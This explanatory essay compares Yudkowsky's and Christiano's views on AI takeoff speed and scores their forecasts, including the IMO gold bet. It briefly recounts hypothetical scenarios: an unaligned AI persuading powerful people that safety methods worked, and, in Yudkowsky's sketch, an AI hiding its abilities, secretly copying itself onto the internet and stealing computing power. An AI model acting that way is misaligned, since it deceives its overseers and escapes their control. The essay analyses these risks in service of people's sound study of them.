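In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that we should watch for the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, instead of economic growth. This point could come years before growth speeds up, because the abilities an AI needs to take power may differ from those it needs to transform the economy, and may take effect sooner.

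AI might be able to seize power before it speeds up the economy, partly because AI has to be cheaper than workers to replace them across the economy, while a single very capable AI that secretly directs a political faction could be worth running at a million dollars a day. It also takes time to design products, build factories and compete with established firms. Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years, which is less time than many new products need to take over a market.

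Kokotajlo thinks an unaligned AI might not need to conquer anyone. It might only need to persuade powerful people that their safety methods had worked and that the critics were paranoid, which many respected people would probably be saying already. Rival governments might also keep their best AI for themselves, so that it never reached the market. Kokotajlo later added Yudkowsky's point about red tape to his list of reasons why growth might come too late to serve as a warning.

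Kokotajlo draws a parallel with European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and he thinks it was already too late for anyone else to change the outcome. Yet world output was still close to its old trend, and growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on one analogy, and says that with AI the point of no return could also come at the same time as faster growth or years after it.

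Christiano discussed the argument with him and still expected output growth to speed up first. He thought AI products would take far less time to develop than earlier products had, so companies could use them in the months or years before much better versions existed. The slow reorganisation of firms in 2026 is a reason to doubt that companies could deploy AI that quickly, at least for the AI of that year.

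Kokotajlo would judge a takeoff by signs other than economic growth, such as whether smaller failures give warning, whether many people are alarmed, and whether several projects are close together or one is far ahead. These can change a great deal while growth stays near 3%. AI went from struggling with school mathematics to proving a famous conjecture in about four years, with no visible effect on world output.

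## Whether self-improvement would begin gradually

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

Christiano also expected runaway growth, but he wrote in "Takeoff speeds" that AI would be "mediocre at self-improvement" before it was great at it, and so would speed up AI research significantly before it did so radically. On this view, self-improvement would begin well before Good's machine existed. Toby Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" in a similarly broad sense in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where it covers everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing most of it.

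Yudkowsky replied that even in simple models where everything changes continuously, self-improvement does not grow in proportion to the quality of the design. He gave a nuclear chain reaction as an example.

### Just below one and just above it

Physicists describe a chain reaction by its multiplication factor, *k*. In his debate with Hanson, quoted in *Why AI may not foom*, Yudkowsky defined it as the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that split another. The University of Idaho textbook chapter *Neutron multiplication factor* defines it as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

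After *n* generations, the number of neutrons has been multiplied by *k*^*n*. The table starts with a million neutrons and uses Yudkowsky's two values of *k*.

| Generations | Neutrons left if *k* = 0.999 | Neutrons if *k* = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 905,000 | 1,105,000 |
| 1,000 | 368,000 | 2.7 million |
| 10,000 | 45 | 22 billion |

The two factors differ by only 0.2%, yet after 10,000 generations one reaction has grown about 22,000-fold and the other has almost stopped. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that nothing new happens to the atoms at the threshold. A little more uranium moves the factor smoothly from just below 1 to just above it.

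But how fast the reaction grows depends on the length of each generation as well as on *k*. The Chicago pile ran at a *k* of about 1.0006 in December 1942, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Some neutrons emerge seconds after an atom splits, which slows the reaction enough for people to control it. If each generation of AI takes six months to build and is twice as good as the last, AI improves fourfold in a year, which is fast but leaves people time to notice. The sudden takeoff Yudkowsky expected would also require short generations.

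The unfinished pile also fits Christiano's argument better than it first appears. Without an outside supply of neutrons, the reaction in a pile below the threshold dies out, but with a steady supply the neutron level settles at 1/(1 − *k*) times what the supply would produce alone. This multiple is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago measured this rise as they stacked the pile and used it to predict which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining.

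Human researchers also supply AI research with improvements from outside the AI. Suppose each improvement to an AI lets it find half an improvement more on average. The AI would then double the progress people make, but it would soon stall if they stopped working. Such an AI would be mediocre at self-improvement in the way Christiano described, and its effect would grow as it approached the threshold of one further improvement per improvement. The arithmetic doesn't determine how long the approach would take, though, and only one laboratory might see it happening.

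A commenter on the transcript that Yudkowsky and Christiano published objected that the multiplication factor in a nuclear pile is a different quantity from the number of neutrons. The number of neutrons grows explosively, but the factor depends on the amount of uranium and changes only as fast as people add uranium or move the control rods. In the simplest models of self-improving AI, intelligence is both quantities, so the commenter thought fire might be a better comparison.

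This difference could support either side's argument. A more intelligent AI might find improvements faster and so raise its own factor, making its growth more explosive than the neutrons'. Or it might use up the easy improvements, and the factor would drop below 1 again.

### Ten thousand years, or a month

Yudkowsky also argued from history. He wrote that over the last 10,000 years, a very short time in evolutionary terms, humans have gone from being mediocre at improving their mental systems to being barely able to put together an AI. He therefore recast Christiano's sentence to say that AI mediocre at self-improvement would arrive a month before AI that was great at it. He added that the gap might even be an hour, but that the difference between a month and an hour hardly mattered.

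The comparison between evolution and AI depends on how one converts evolutionary time into AI research time. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander matches the 500 million years since the Cambrian period with AI research since 1955. On that scale, the seven million years separating chimpanzees from humans correspond to about one year of AI research, and Yudkowsky's 10,000 years to about twelve hours. Alexander calls the comparison "very very unlikely and forced".

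Measuring those 10,000 years on evolution's timescale is also a problem, because people, not evolution, were improving writing, mathematics and science, and on a human timescale it took some 400 generations. Christiano made a related point in the chat, saying that expecting AI to overtake people only once it could double its ability in ten seconds was like expecting human culture to be infinitely fast when it overtook evolution. He said the obvious prediction was that culture would overtake evolution when it became equally fast.

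Yudkowsky replied by asking when our ancestors' intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution. Nobody can give a date, but Christiano's argument doesn't depend on one. If culture sped up continuously from almost nothing, it must have matched evolution's pace before far exceeding it.

Yudkowsky thought AI might skip the slow early stage of self-improvement because it could read its own source code and experiment on copies of itself, which humans have never been able to do. He sketched a case in which DeepMind uses an AI on a dozen internal experiments, where it helps a little with building smaller AIs. The next version works on itself and produces a better designer, which rebuilds itself again. The excited researchers give it ten times as much computing power. It becomes deeply general, realises that it should hide its abilities, and secretly builds another version of itself elsewhere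 on the internet, which steals more computing power and keeps improving until it is superintelligent.

Yudkowsky stressed that this scenario was only one possibility and that his view didn't depend on its details. It illustrates his point that 95% of the technology needn't bring 95% of the effect. But it also includes an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement, as Christiano predicted, so they disagree about how long that stage lasts and how much happens outside the laboratory during it.

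### Each doubling sooner than the last

Christiano's model in the chat starts when people and AI together make AI progress twice as fast as before. He suggested that the pace might double again after six months, and again after another three. If the intervals keep halving, they total 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months. With five months left, the pace has doubled only once since the start, and most of the remaining doublings come in the last few weeks.

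These intervals follow if every doubling takes the same amount of work. Work that takes a year at the original pace takes six months at twice that pace and three months at four times that pace. But later improvements may be harder to find. In the next table, the first interval is always six months, and each doubling takes a fixed multiple of the work the previous one took.

| Work compared with the previous doubling | First four intervals, in months | Result |
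|---|---|---|
| The same | 6, 3, 1.5, 0.8 | All further doublings fit within 12 months |
| 1.5 times | 6, 4.5, 3.4, 2.5 | All further doublings fit within 24 months |
| 2 times | 6, 6, 6, 6 | The pace doubles every six months |
| 3 times | 6, 9, 13.5, 20 | The doublings take longer and longer |

The threshold in this model is 2, which plays the same role as *k* = 1 did for the pile. Below 2, AI researchers improve faster than the research gets harder, so progress keeps accelerating. Above 2, the first doubling still brings a burst of progress, but progress then slows. No real process could follow the top row for long. After six intervals, the next doubling would take less than three days, but experiments take time to run and new chips take months to make.

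In the model, an explosion occurs, as Yudkowsky argues, but it begins gradually, as Christiano argues. The gradual beginning is little reassurance about timing, because an outside observer might see AI progress only double in speed about a year before the explosion finished.

### When AI's contribution passes people's

Christiano expected the change to become visible when AI's contribution to a field passed people's. He described total output as *x* + *y*, where *x* is people's contribution and *y* is AI's, which is growing faster. For example, human researchers might produce 100 units of progress every year while AI's contribution doubles annually.

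| AI's contribution | Total | Growth of the total | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 125 | – | 20% |
| 50 | 150 | 20% | 33% |
| 100 | 200 | 33% | 50% |
| 200 | 300 | 50% | 67% |

AI improves at the same rate throughout, but overall growth speeds up because AI's contribution, which grows faster than the rest, becomes a larger share of the total. Christiano therefore expected "a somewhat rapid change" in growth around the crossover. He thought one could estimate the time until takeoff from how long AI took to double its impact at that point.

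In the conversation he and colleagues published, Christiano also accounted for AI's effect on its own progress. AI output might double once a year for several years while people did most of the research. Once AI took over the research, the next doublings would take six months and then three. Sudden spending near the end could shorten the earlier intervals, as when work on Go moved from a few programmers to DeepMind. Yudkowsky said his view allowed for such a surge in spending but didn't require one.

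He pictured the crossover differently. Once somebody has a working artificial brain, he wrote, they can make it 100 times as large by using 100 times as many processors, and run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast. It would then have more brainpower than its designers and could design something substantially smarter. In the table's terms, AI's contribution might go from almost nothing to 10,000 without passing through 50 or 100.

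Computing power makes this kind of jump possible, because a company can run many copies of a newly trained AI. But it can also run many copies of the previous year's AI. The jump Yudkowsky describes therefore requires the earlier AI to be almost useless for research even in large numbers.

He did think that was likely. He described AI as less useful than a human civilisation "in fundamental ways", because it was less complete and less self-contained. He compared this to our ancestors, whose numbers depended on the food the savanna supplied until they began to increase it themselves. If AI research needs ten skills and an AI has nine, people must supply the tenth, however many copies of the AI there are. But the AI would already be using the other nine to speed up those people's work.

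### From a two-year foom to a two-hour foom

Christiano argued that an AI able to foom in a day would come years after one able to foom in a month. A week later, Cotra tried to find out what he and Yudkowsky still disagreed about. Yudkowsky had said the gap between subhuman and superhuman AI might be two hours or a couple of years. Christiano ruled out two hours, because an AI that could foom in two years would come first. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower system would come first, but not that it had to come more than two years before the faster one.

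Christiano thought people could in principle measure how long each AI would take to foom by itself and plot the results. He guessed that this time halves about once a year. The table applies his guess to AIs that begin improving themselves in different years, assuming the first would need sixteen years.

| Year the AI starts | Time it needs | Year it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 years | 16 |
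| 1 | 8 years | 9 |
| 2 | 4 years | 6 |
| 3 | 2 years | 5 |
| 4 | 1 year | 5 |
| 5 | 6 months | 5.5 |
| 6 | 3 months | 6.25 |

The AIs from years 3 and 4 finish first. Faster ones appear too late to finish first, and the two-hour AI would not appear until about year 16. More precisely, the first AI to finish takes about 1.44 times the figure's halving time, or roughly seventeen months here. If the figure halved every month, the first AI to finish would take about six weeks to foom.

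For a two-hour AI to appear before a two-year AI had finished, the time needed would have to fall by a factor of nearly 9,000 within two years, halving in less than two months each time. The current pace of research gives little reason to expect this unless AI is already doing much of the work.

Yudkowsky's better objection is that there may be no smooth curve to extrapolate. He didn't think GPT-3 would foom even if it had a billion times as long. Christiano agreed, since GPT-3 would just finish one web page and start writing another. But Christiano distinguished being able to foom from trying to. He thought even a system built to foom would at first be too slow to be useful, so nobody was building one.

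Cotra suggested that both men expected the time an AI needs to improve itself unaided to fall from infinity to some finite number, and that Yudkowsky expected the first finite number to be small while Christiano expected it to be large. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement. The table supports Christiano's view only if there are AIs that match its upper rows. If no AI can improve itself unaided until the time needed is already a few days, the first one to start will finish before any other.

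### Whether anyone can measure the pace

Christiano's doublings make sense only if the pace of AI research can be measured. When he asked Yudkowsky whether it could, Yudkowsky answered "obviously not" and asked what the graph's vertical axis would be. Yudkowsky had a rough feeling that AI had moved faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but admitted that he couldn't say what exactly had moved faster.

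Christiano proposed measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, and how quickly results improve when spending stays the same. Yudkowsky thought the first measure would be "a cool thing to measure" but not obviously relevant to anything important. Christiano conceded that the hard part might be combining many tasks into a single measure that people cared about.

A week later, Christiano gave the example of image classification. The computing power needed to train a program to classify a standard set of images had been taking a little over a year to halve. He expected the computing power needed for an AI to foom to fall in a similar way, but more slowly. Researchers have since measured the efficiency of language models in the same way, so Yudkowsky was too quick to dismiss the idea that such trends could be measured. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the efficiency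 gain from transformers depends heavily on the scale at which one measures it. Efficiency figures are also a poor guide to whether an AI is about to acquire the last skill it needs to work alone.

The other difficulty was how to treat the work that people still do. Yudkowsky asked whether the prediction would come true if a narrow AI designed better chips and researchers could then write a paper in one month instead of two. Christiano said it would come true if the whole field moved twice as fast. Yudkowsky then asked whether there would be no foom if AI sped up everything except journal editors.

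Christiano said he meant the improvement in overall output, including any bottlenecks in practice. If a human gatekeeper always limited progress, the doubling would never happen and he would have been wrong. This makes his forecast more fragile than his smooth curves suggest, because if people must do a fifth of the work at their usual speed, research can speed up at most fivefold, which allows two of his doublings but not a third.

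However, a gatekeeper such as a journal that stops people and AI from working faster together won't necessarily stop an AI from working alone, because an AI that is secretly improving itself doesn't submit papers. Christiano said his argument still held if the AI worked alone, since it should still overtake people when it was about as fast as they were. But the doubling of the whole field that was supposed to come first would then not happen, and outsiders would lose their warning.

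### How much AI helped AI research by 2026

AI companies increasingly use AI in their own research, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. AI writes code, analyses papers and generates training data, but the report found that it still struggled with longer and less well-defined tasks.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a small but complete example of AI self-improvement. Gemini models proposed changes to programs, and a computer tested them and kept the best. One change produced a 23% speedup in a calculation used to train Gemini, which cut the model's total training time by 1%. This is close to what one would expect from an AI that is "mediocre at self-improvement".

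Small gains like this are hard to add up, partly because people misjudge how much AI helps them. METR tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) by letting sixteen programmers use AI on about half of 246 tasks, chosen at random. They took 19% longer when they could use it, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. AI became much better at programming over the next year and a half, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to distrust researchers' estimates of their own speed.

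By 2026 AI could do some research better than specialists. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten measurable faults in small models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

Judging which research is worth doing was harder. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts about which proposal was better 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), two scored near chance and one below it. Epoch AI saw similar weaknesses when it tried models on its own work. The models reused existing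 ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.

AI was therefore strongest where a computer could score the result, and people still had to choose many of the problems. This looks more like Christiano's mixture of people and AI than Yudkowsky's lone prototype. "A month before" also looks wrong as a general translation, since AlphaEvolve was improving Gemini's training more than a year and a half before December 2026. Yudkowsky could reply that these systems were still below the threshold, because none kept improving without people. If good judgement is the missing skill, an AI that acquired it could use a great deal of existing ability at once.

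### An explosion in software alone

The fastest takeoff Christiano found plausible in 2021 was a "software-only singularity", in which AI takes over AI research and improves its own programs so quickly that there is no time to build factories or change the economy. For this to happen, AI would have to replace people completely in research, and earlier systems would have to have had little physical effect on the economy. He thought this "kind of unlikely but at least coherent".

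Yudkowsky expected software to matter more and more as AGI approached. He guessed that doubling hardware might bring AGI forward by about three months, while Christiano thought a doubling was worth about a year of software progress. Christiano expected that making and improving hardware and software would account for 10–20% of world output by the time AI took over its own improvement. Yudkowsky said that if AI was speeding up the whole chipmaking process and nothing else was holding it back, chips would play a larger part in a foom (rapid self-improvement) than he usually imagined.

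Forethought considers whether progress would keep accelerating once AI could do all of AI development, from choosing research questions to building and testing new systems, even if the supply of chips stayed fixed. As in the table of doublings, that depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than the problems get harder.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimated the returns on software research. Their range implies that each doubling takes roughly 1.2 to 5.7 times as much work as the last, with a middle value of about 1.8. Since the threshold is 2, this range is consistent with either an explosion or a burst that fades. They gave about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

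These judgements rest on uncertain inputs, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could make the explosion smaller. Even so, three years of progress in one year would be far slower than a two-hour foom, though still fast enough for several generations of AI to arrive before most businesses were fully using the first.

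## The forecasts each side made and how they turned out

In the commentary, Yudkowsky claimed that the record already favoured him. He wrote that the sort of people who found Hanson's arguments convincing in 2008 were later caught "flatfooted" by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, and that Christiano's essay would appeal to the same people. Christiano disagreed in the comments under their published transcript, writing that GPT-3 was much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's and that AlphaGo was very unsurprising. But he thought it was hard to tell whom events had surprised unless people stated their forecasts in advance.

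Christiano offered to bet on any topic Yudkowsky chose. He admitted that he constantly saw things that looked like evidence for Yudkowsky's view, such as a machine-learning paper with a surprisingly large effect, but said he saw more evidence for his own. He acknowledged that he might be fooling himself about this, and thought bets would correct for hindsight.

Yudkowsky answered that their views implied much the same about the near future. He described his own story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply" and Christiano's as smooth growth that continued until it ended the world smoothly. Both of them, he said, would forecast the next few years by extending the same straight lines. Christiano thought they probably did disagree about those years, but said that if they didn't, Yudkowsky shouldn't point to the world five years later as proof that he had been right.

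Yudkowsky also asked why Christiano needed an opponent. Christiano could publish his view of the next five years and get credit if it came true, as Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, had for predicting the success of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Christiano replied that forecasts from only one side would be hard to score. He thought surprising things happened rarely, while Yudkowsky thought they happened all the time. If Christiano made twenty forecasts and two failed, nobody would know whether Yudkowsky had expected more failures or fewer.

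Christiano wanted both of them to assign probabilities to the same events. He imagined five events, each of which Yudkowsky gave a 20% chance and Christiano gave 5%. If the events are independent and none happens, the result favours Christiano by a factor of (0.95/0.80)^5, or about 2.4. If exactly one happens, the result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about 2, so even a short list could have provided some evidence about whose forecasts were better.

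Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding an event to bet on. Yudkowsky named several that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including $10 trillion spent on training a single model and ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and he expected the $10 trillion model only after people had already faced the danger from AI. He offered a bet on economic growth, giving a 25% chance to four straight years of growth above 10% before 2045, but Yudkowsky could win it only when the world was visibly about to end.

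### How they arrived at the Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems over two days. Contestants get four and a half hours a day, and each problem is worth seven points. A gold medal usually takes five complete solutions, though in some years four are enough.

Yudkowsky asked Christiano what theorem-proving programs shouldn't be able to do within five years. Christiano answered that an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was "significantly more than 5 years away". His median forecast was that in five years AI would solve 10% of the problems on the organisers' shortlist, excluding geometry and three-variable inequalities. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised at all by a run of shocking headlines in 2023, followed by a gold medal in 2024.

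Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2024 at about 1%, soon raised that to 2%, and put the chance by the end of 2025 at under 4%. Another commenter pointed out that the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was 8% for 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky replied, "Ha! Okay then," and put his own probability at 16% or more.

Christiano had competed in the Olympiad and had based his earlier estimate on his memory of 2008. When he looked up recent problems and medal cutoffs, he found that solving four problems had been enough for a gold more often than he had thought, and that some years had several problems of kinds that suit a machine. He raised his probability of an AI winning a gold to 8% and gave a 4% chance of it solving the hardest problem. He counted problem 6 as the hardest, or problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry or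 if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) set out the final numbers that February. The bet was on whether an AI would win gold at an International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025, under the contest's time limits. The AI had to be built before the contest it won. The two men staked credibility, which Christiano measured in bits. One bit is the amount of evidence that doubles the odds in favour of one side.

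| Result | Chance, Yudkowsky | Chance, Christiano | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold | 16% | 8% | 16/8 = 2, or 1 bit for Yudkowsky |
| No AI wins gold | 84% | 92% | 92/84 = 1.10, or 0.13 bits for Christiano |

A gold would be much stronger evidence than no gold because both men thought a gold unlikely. Christiano would have needed seven or eight results without a gold (second row) to cancel one with a gold (first row). Either forecaster could also expect only weak evidence from one result. If Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right, the result would favour him by 0.05 bits on average, and if Christiano's 8% was right, it would favour Christiano by 0.04 bits on average.

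Christiano also wrote that an AI winning IMO gold might raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. These are large updates, which multiply the odds by 2 and 2.3. Yet in the same post he called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Theorem proving had almost no trend to extend, had attracted little investment and was worth little money, so it lacked the conditions under which he expected smooth progress.

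Some readers thought even one bit was too much. One would have raised Yudkowsky's weight by about 5% after a win, because neither man had spent much effort on the question. Another would have taken Yudkowsky's side of the bet, though probably for different reasons. Christiano replied that most deep learning researchers would probably go even higher than 16%, but guessed that most AI academics would side with him. He was uneasy about this and wished Yudkowsky held the more unusual opinion. These views suggest that people could expect an early gold without expecting a fast takeoff. A win for Yudkowsky would show that Christiano had been too pessimistic about mathematics, but it would be much weaker evidence for a core of generality.

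### The contest of July 2025

In 2024, Google's systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal, but people first had to translate the problems into formal mathematical language. The systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others (Willison, 2025). Christiano had said that a silver wouldn't count for either side.

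Shortly before the next contest, traders put the chance of a gold at 45% on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market where people bet play money. Some of them had argued about whether a new model could win the bet with the 2024 problems. Christiano replied there that he would judge only by the 2025 contest, and he posted detailed terms:

- The software, the computers and the chosen settings all had to exist before 15 July.
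- The AI had four and a half hours for each day's problems.
- It could write many drafts, but had to choose one final proof for each problem.
- Only complete solutions counted.
- A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best one.

According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025), no AI had reached a gold-medal score before that year's IMO began. Within a week, Google and OpenAI each announced complete solutions to the same five problems. Both scored 35 points out of 42, the cutoff for gold.

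The next table draws on Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). The difficulty ratings come from Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, who rates the easiest problems at about 5 and the hardest at 50.

| Problem | Subject | Difficulty | What the AI systems did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved it, using paragraphs of algebra where a person would see the key step in a picture |
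| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved it by long calculation |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved it by the obvious route |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved it much as people do |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved it much as people do |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Failed, without even finding the right answer |

The results met Christiano's terms, as far as outsiders could tell. The Olympiad's president confirmed Google's score, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). OpenAI had not arranged official marking, so it had three former medallists grade each proof. Both companies kept to the contest's hours and used no outside tools. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that such results depend heavily on conditions like how many attempts a team makes before showing one, and he declined to comment on any result whose method the company hadn't disclosed beforehand. Christiano had anticipated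 part of this problem and promised to give companies the benefit of the doubt if they made the attempt within a week of the contest. He later confirmed that he had lost the bet.

Christiano's forecast for the hardest problem did better. Problem 6 counted as the hardest under his rule because it was combinatorics, and neither company's AI solved it. He had also guessed that an AI good enough for gold would have only about a 20% chance of solving all six problems, and suspected Yudkowsky would put the chance higher. Yudkowsky hadn't given a number for either event, so Christiano could claim no bits for them.

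The year's problems were unusually easy for machines. Epoch AI found that only one other contest since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or below for difficulty. In May, Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 from an American contest. Epoch AI concluded that the medal showed better reliability more than new ability. That is a good reason not to read too much into the medal, but it doesn't reduce Yudkowsky's bit, because Christiano had already doubled his figure from 4% to 8% to allow for an easy year.

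The way AI reached gold fits Christiano's picture better than the date does. A silver came first. Then two large companies reached gold with the same score in the same week, and a smaller one, Harmonic, solved the same five problems with formal proofs. No weird prototype had left everyone else behind. Yudkowsky had suggested a shocking headline followed by a gold the next year. Both happened in that order, but each came one year later than he had suggested.

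The kind of AI that won surprised Christiano, though. He had mainly worried that a specialised theorem prover would get lucky. OpenAI won with an experimental language model that it said it had hardly trained for the Olympiad, using methods it expected to help with other work that is hard to check. If OpenAI's account is right, the result is stronger evidence of general ability than Christiano's reasons for discounting the bet implied.

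### Mathematics since the medal

Christiano's median forecast for November 2026, made five years earlier, was far too low. He had expected AI to solve a tenth of certain problems meant for school pupils, but by then AI was proving theorems that professional mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. That month Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a computer science conjecture open since the late 1970s.

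Even people impressed by the gold medal had expected to wait longer for an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, called the medal immensely impressive but said it was obviously not clear that such a proof was on the horizon. He pointed out that contestants get an average of an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. Mathematicians had a proof, found with AI, sixteen months later.

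Progress was faster than either man forecast, and these results are a poor way to choose between their views. Yudkowsky was less wrong about the gold medal, but he still gave it only a 16% chance, and he gave no date for AI that could do research mathematics. Other forecasters were further off. In July 2021 their median forecast for an AI gold was 2043, and a year later it was 2029. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote that public AI progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

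The two views could be told apart by whether useful systems came between the weak ones and the strong ones, and in mathematics many did. OpenAI's Alexander Wei compared four sets of problems by how long they take the best people. AI had moved from school word problems that take about six seconds to contest questions that take a minute, then to harder ones that take ten minutes, and then to Olympiad problems that take a hundred. The last steps were quick. Another OpenAI researcher said the company had gone from 12% on a qualifying exam to Olympiad gold in about fifteen months. This progress is compatible with a gradualist view, but gradualists can't count on gradual progress being slow.

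### Coding assistants

Christiano's most exact business forecast was about Codex, the OpenAI model behind the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. He expected its value to be modest compared with the cost of the research, and its revenue to climb quickly to a starting point below $10 million a year and then double annually. He thought Codex in 2021 was an impressive demonstration but still not useful.

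Yudkowsky would not commit to a specific forecast for Codex. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two years and programmers everywhere adopted it. He could imagine taking a bet in which Christiano described a path for Codex and Yudkowsky took "literally anything else but that". Christiano preferred to bet on whether revenue would be above or below some figure, and they did not agree on a bet.

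Anything else would have won. The table starts Christiano's path at $10 million in 2022, the highest starting point he allowed.

| Year | Christiano's path | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $10 million | Copilot went on general sale in June at $10 a month |
| 2024 | $40 million | Microsoft said Copilot was already a larger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018 |
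| 2025 | $80 million | Two newer assistants, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code, each reached an annual rate of $1 billion |

The two newer products alone were earning about 25 times what the forecast implied for all of 2025. Growing from $10 million to $2 billion in three years takes nearly a sixfold increase every year.

The forecast was far off on speed, but the course of development was closer to what Christiano described, with people building a first version somewhat before it was a really big deal and then improving it. Programmers paid for Copilot when it could do little more than finish a few lines, and they paid more as assistants took on whole tasks. Claude Code is the strongest evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because it went from public release to $1 billion in annualized revenue in about six months. But it entered a market where rivals were already earning hundreds of millions,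 and Anthropic had spent billions on the models behind it.

Christiano had said it would be crazy for a product to come from nowhere and earn $100 billion a year. ChatGPT came closest to this, but on a far smaller scale. OpenAI reportedly earned about $28 million in 2022, while losing around $540 million, and by the second half of 2023 it was earning at an annual rate of more than $1 billion. Christiano had said in advance that a jump from nothing to $1 billion a year wouldn't surprise him much in a field already spending that much each year. So nothing in this market contradicted his rule, though his numbers for the market were much too low.

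He also guessed, less accurately, that almost all AI profits would come from areas that had been nearly as profitable in recent years. Hardly anyone was making money from general-purpose chatbots in 2021. Most of the profit in the following years went to the chipmaker Nvidia, which was already doing well but which he had expected to fall behind.

### Nvidia's margin

In the chat, Christiano estimated that Nvidia sold its graphics chips for about ten times what they cost to make. He didn't think this could last, because Google was catching up with its own chips and he expected customers to move away from Nvidia's eventually. He predicted that Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, and was willing to use TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, for the comparison. He had lost the same bet the year before, when his semiconductor shares rose 50% and Nvidia's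 rose 70%.

He lost again, by a much wider margin, as Nvidia's shares rose roughly eightfold between the chat and the end of 2025 while TSMC's rose about two and a half times. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of its revenue left after the cost of making its products, rose from 65% in the financial year that ended in January 2022 to 75% three years later. Its prices therefore went from about 2.9 times its production costs to 4 times. These figures cover everything Nvidia sells, so they aren't comparable with Christiano's tenfold estimate for particular chips, but they moved in the opposite direction from his forecast.

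Yudkowsky made no forecast of his own here. He said only that readers should be impressed if Christiano beat the market, so he can't claim a win. But he had called Nvidia's large markup "un-Paul-ish", and it lasted for years even though some of the richest companies in the world had strong reasons to undercut it. Google did make progress, and in October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's chips. Still, Nvidia kept an unusually large advantage for longer than Christiano expected, in the industry that matters most to AI. That is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view of how long leads can last, though Nvidia's lead is in chips, which every major AI developer could buy.

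### Guesses about 2024

In their published conversation of November 2021, Yudkowsky asked Christiano for his median forecasts on some everyday questions about 2024, including whether Yudkowsky could hire an artist who spoke no English and talk with them almost seamlessly through a machine. Christiano predicted real-time translation about as good as a fairly skilled bilingual person typing as fast as possible. He thought it would probably work for speech too, with more delay. He also thought that video-call software wouldn't include it as standard, that Google would have a large lead, and that it would cost about a cent a word.

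He was about right on quality. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a model that interpreted aloud between English and Italian. Zoom and Google Meet offered some customers translated captions, but Google didn't begin adding spoken translation to its video calls until 2025. But Google had no clear lead, and the price was far lower than he expected. By late 2024 a leading language model could translate text for less than a hundredth of a cent per word. He also guessed that the whole field would earn tens of millions of dollars a year, but one German company, DeepL, earned more than $100 million in 2024.

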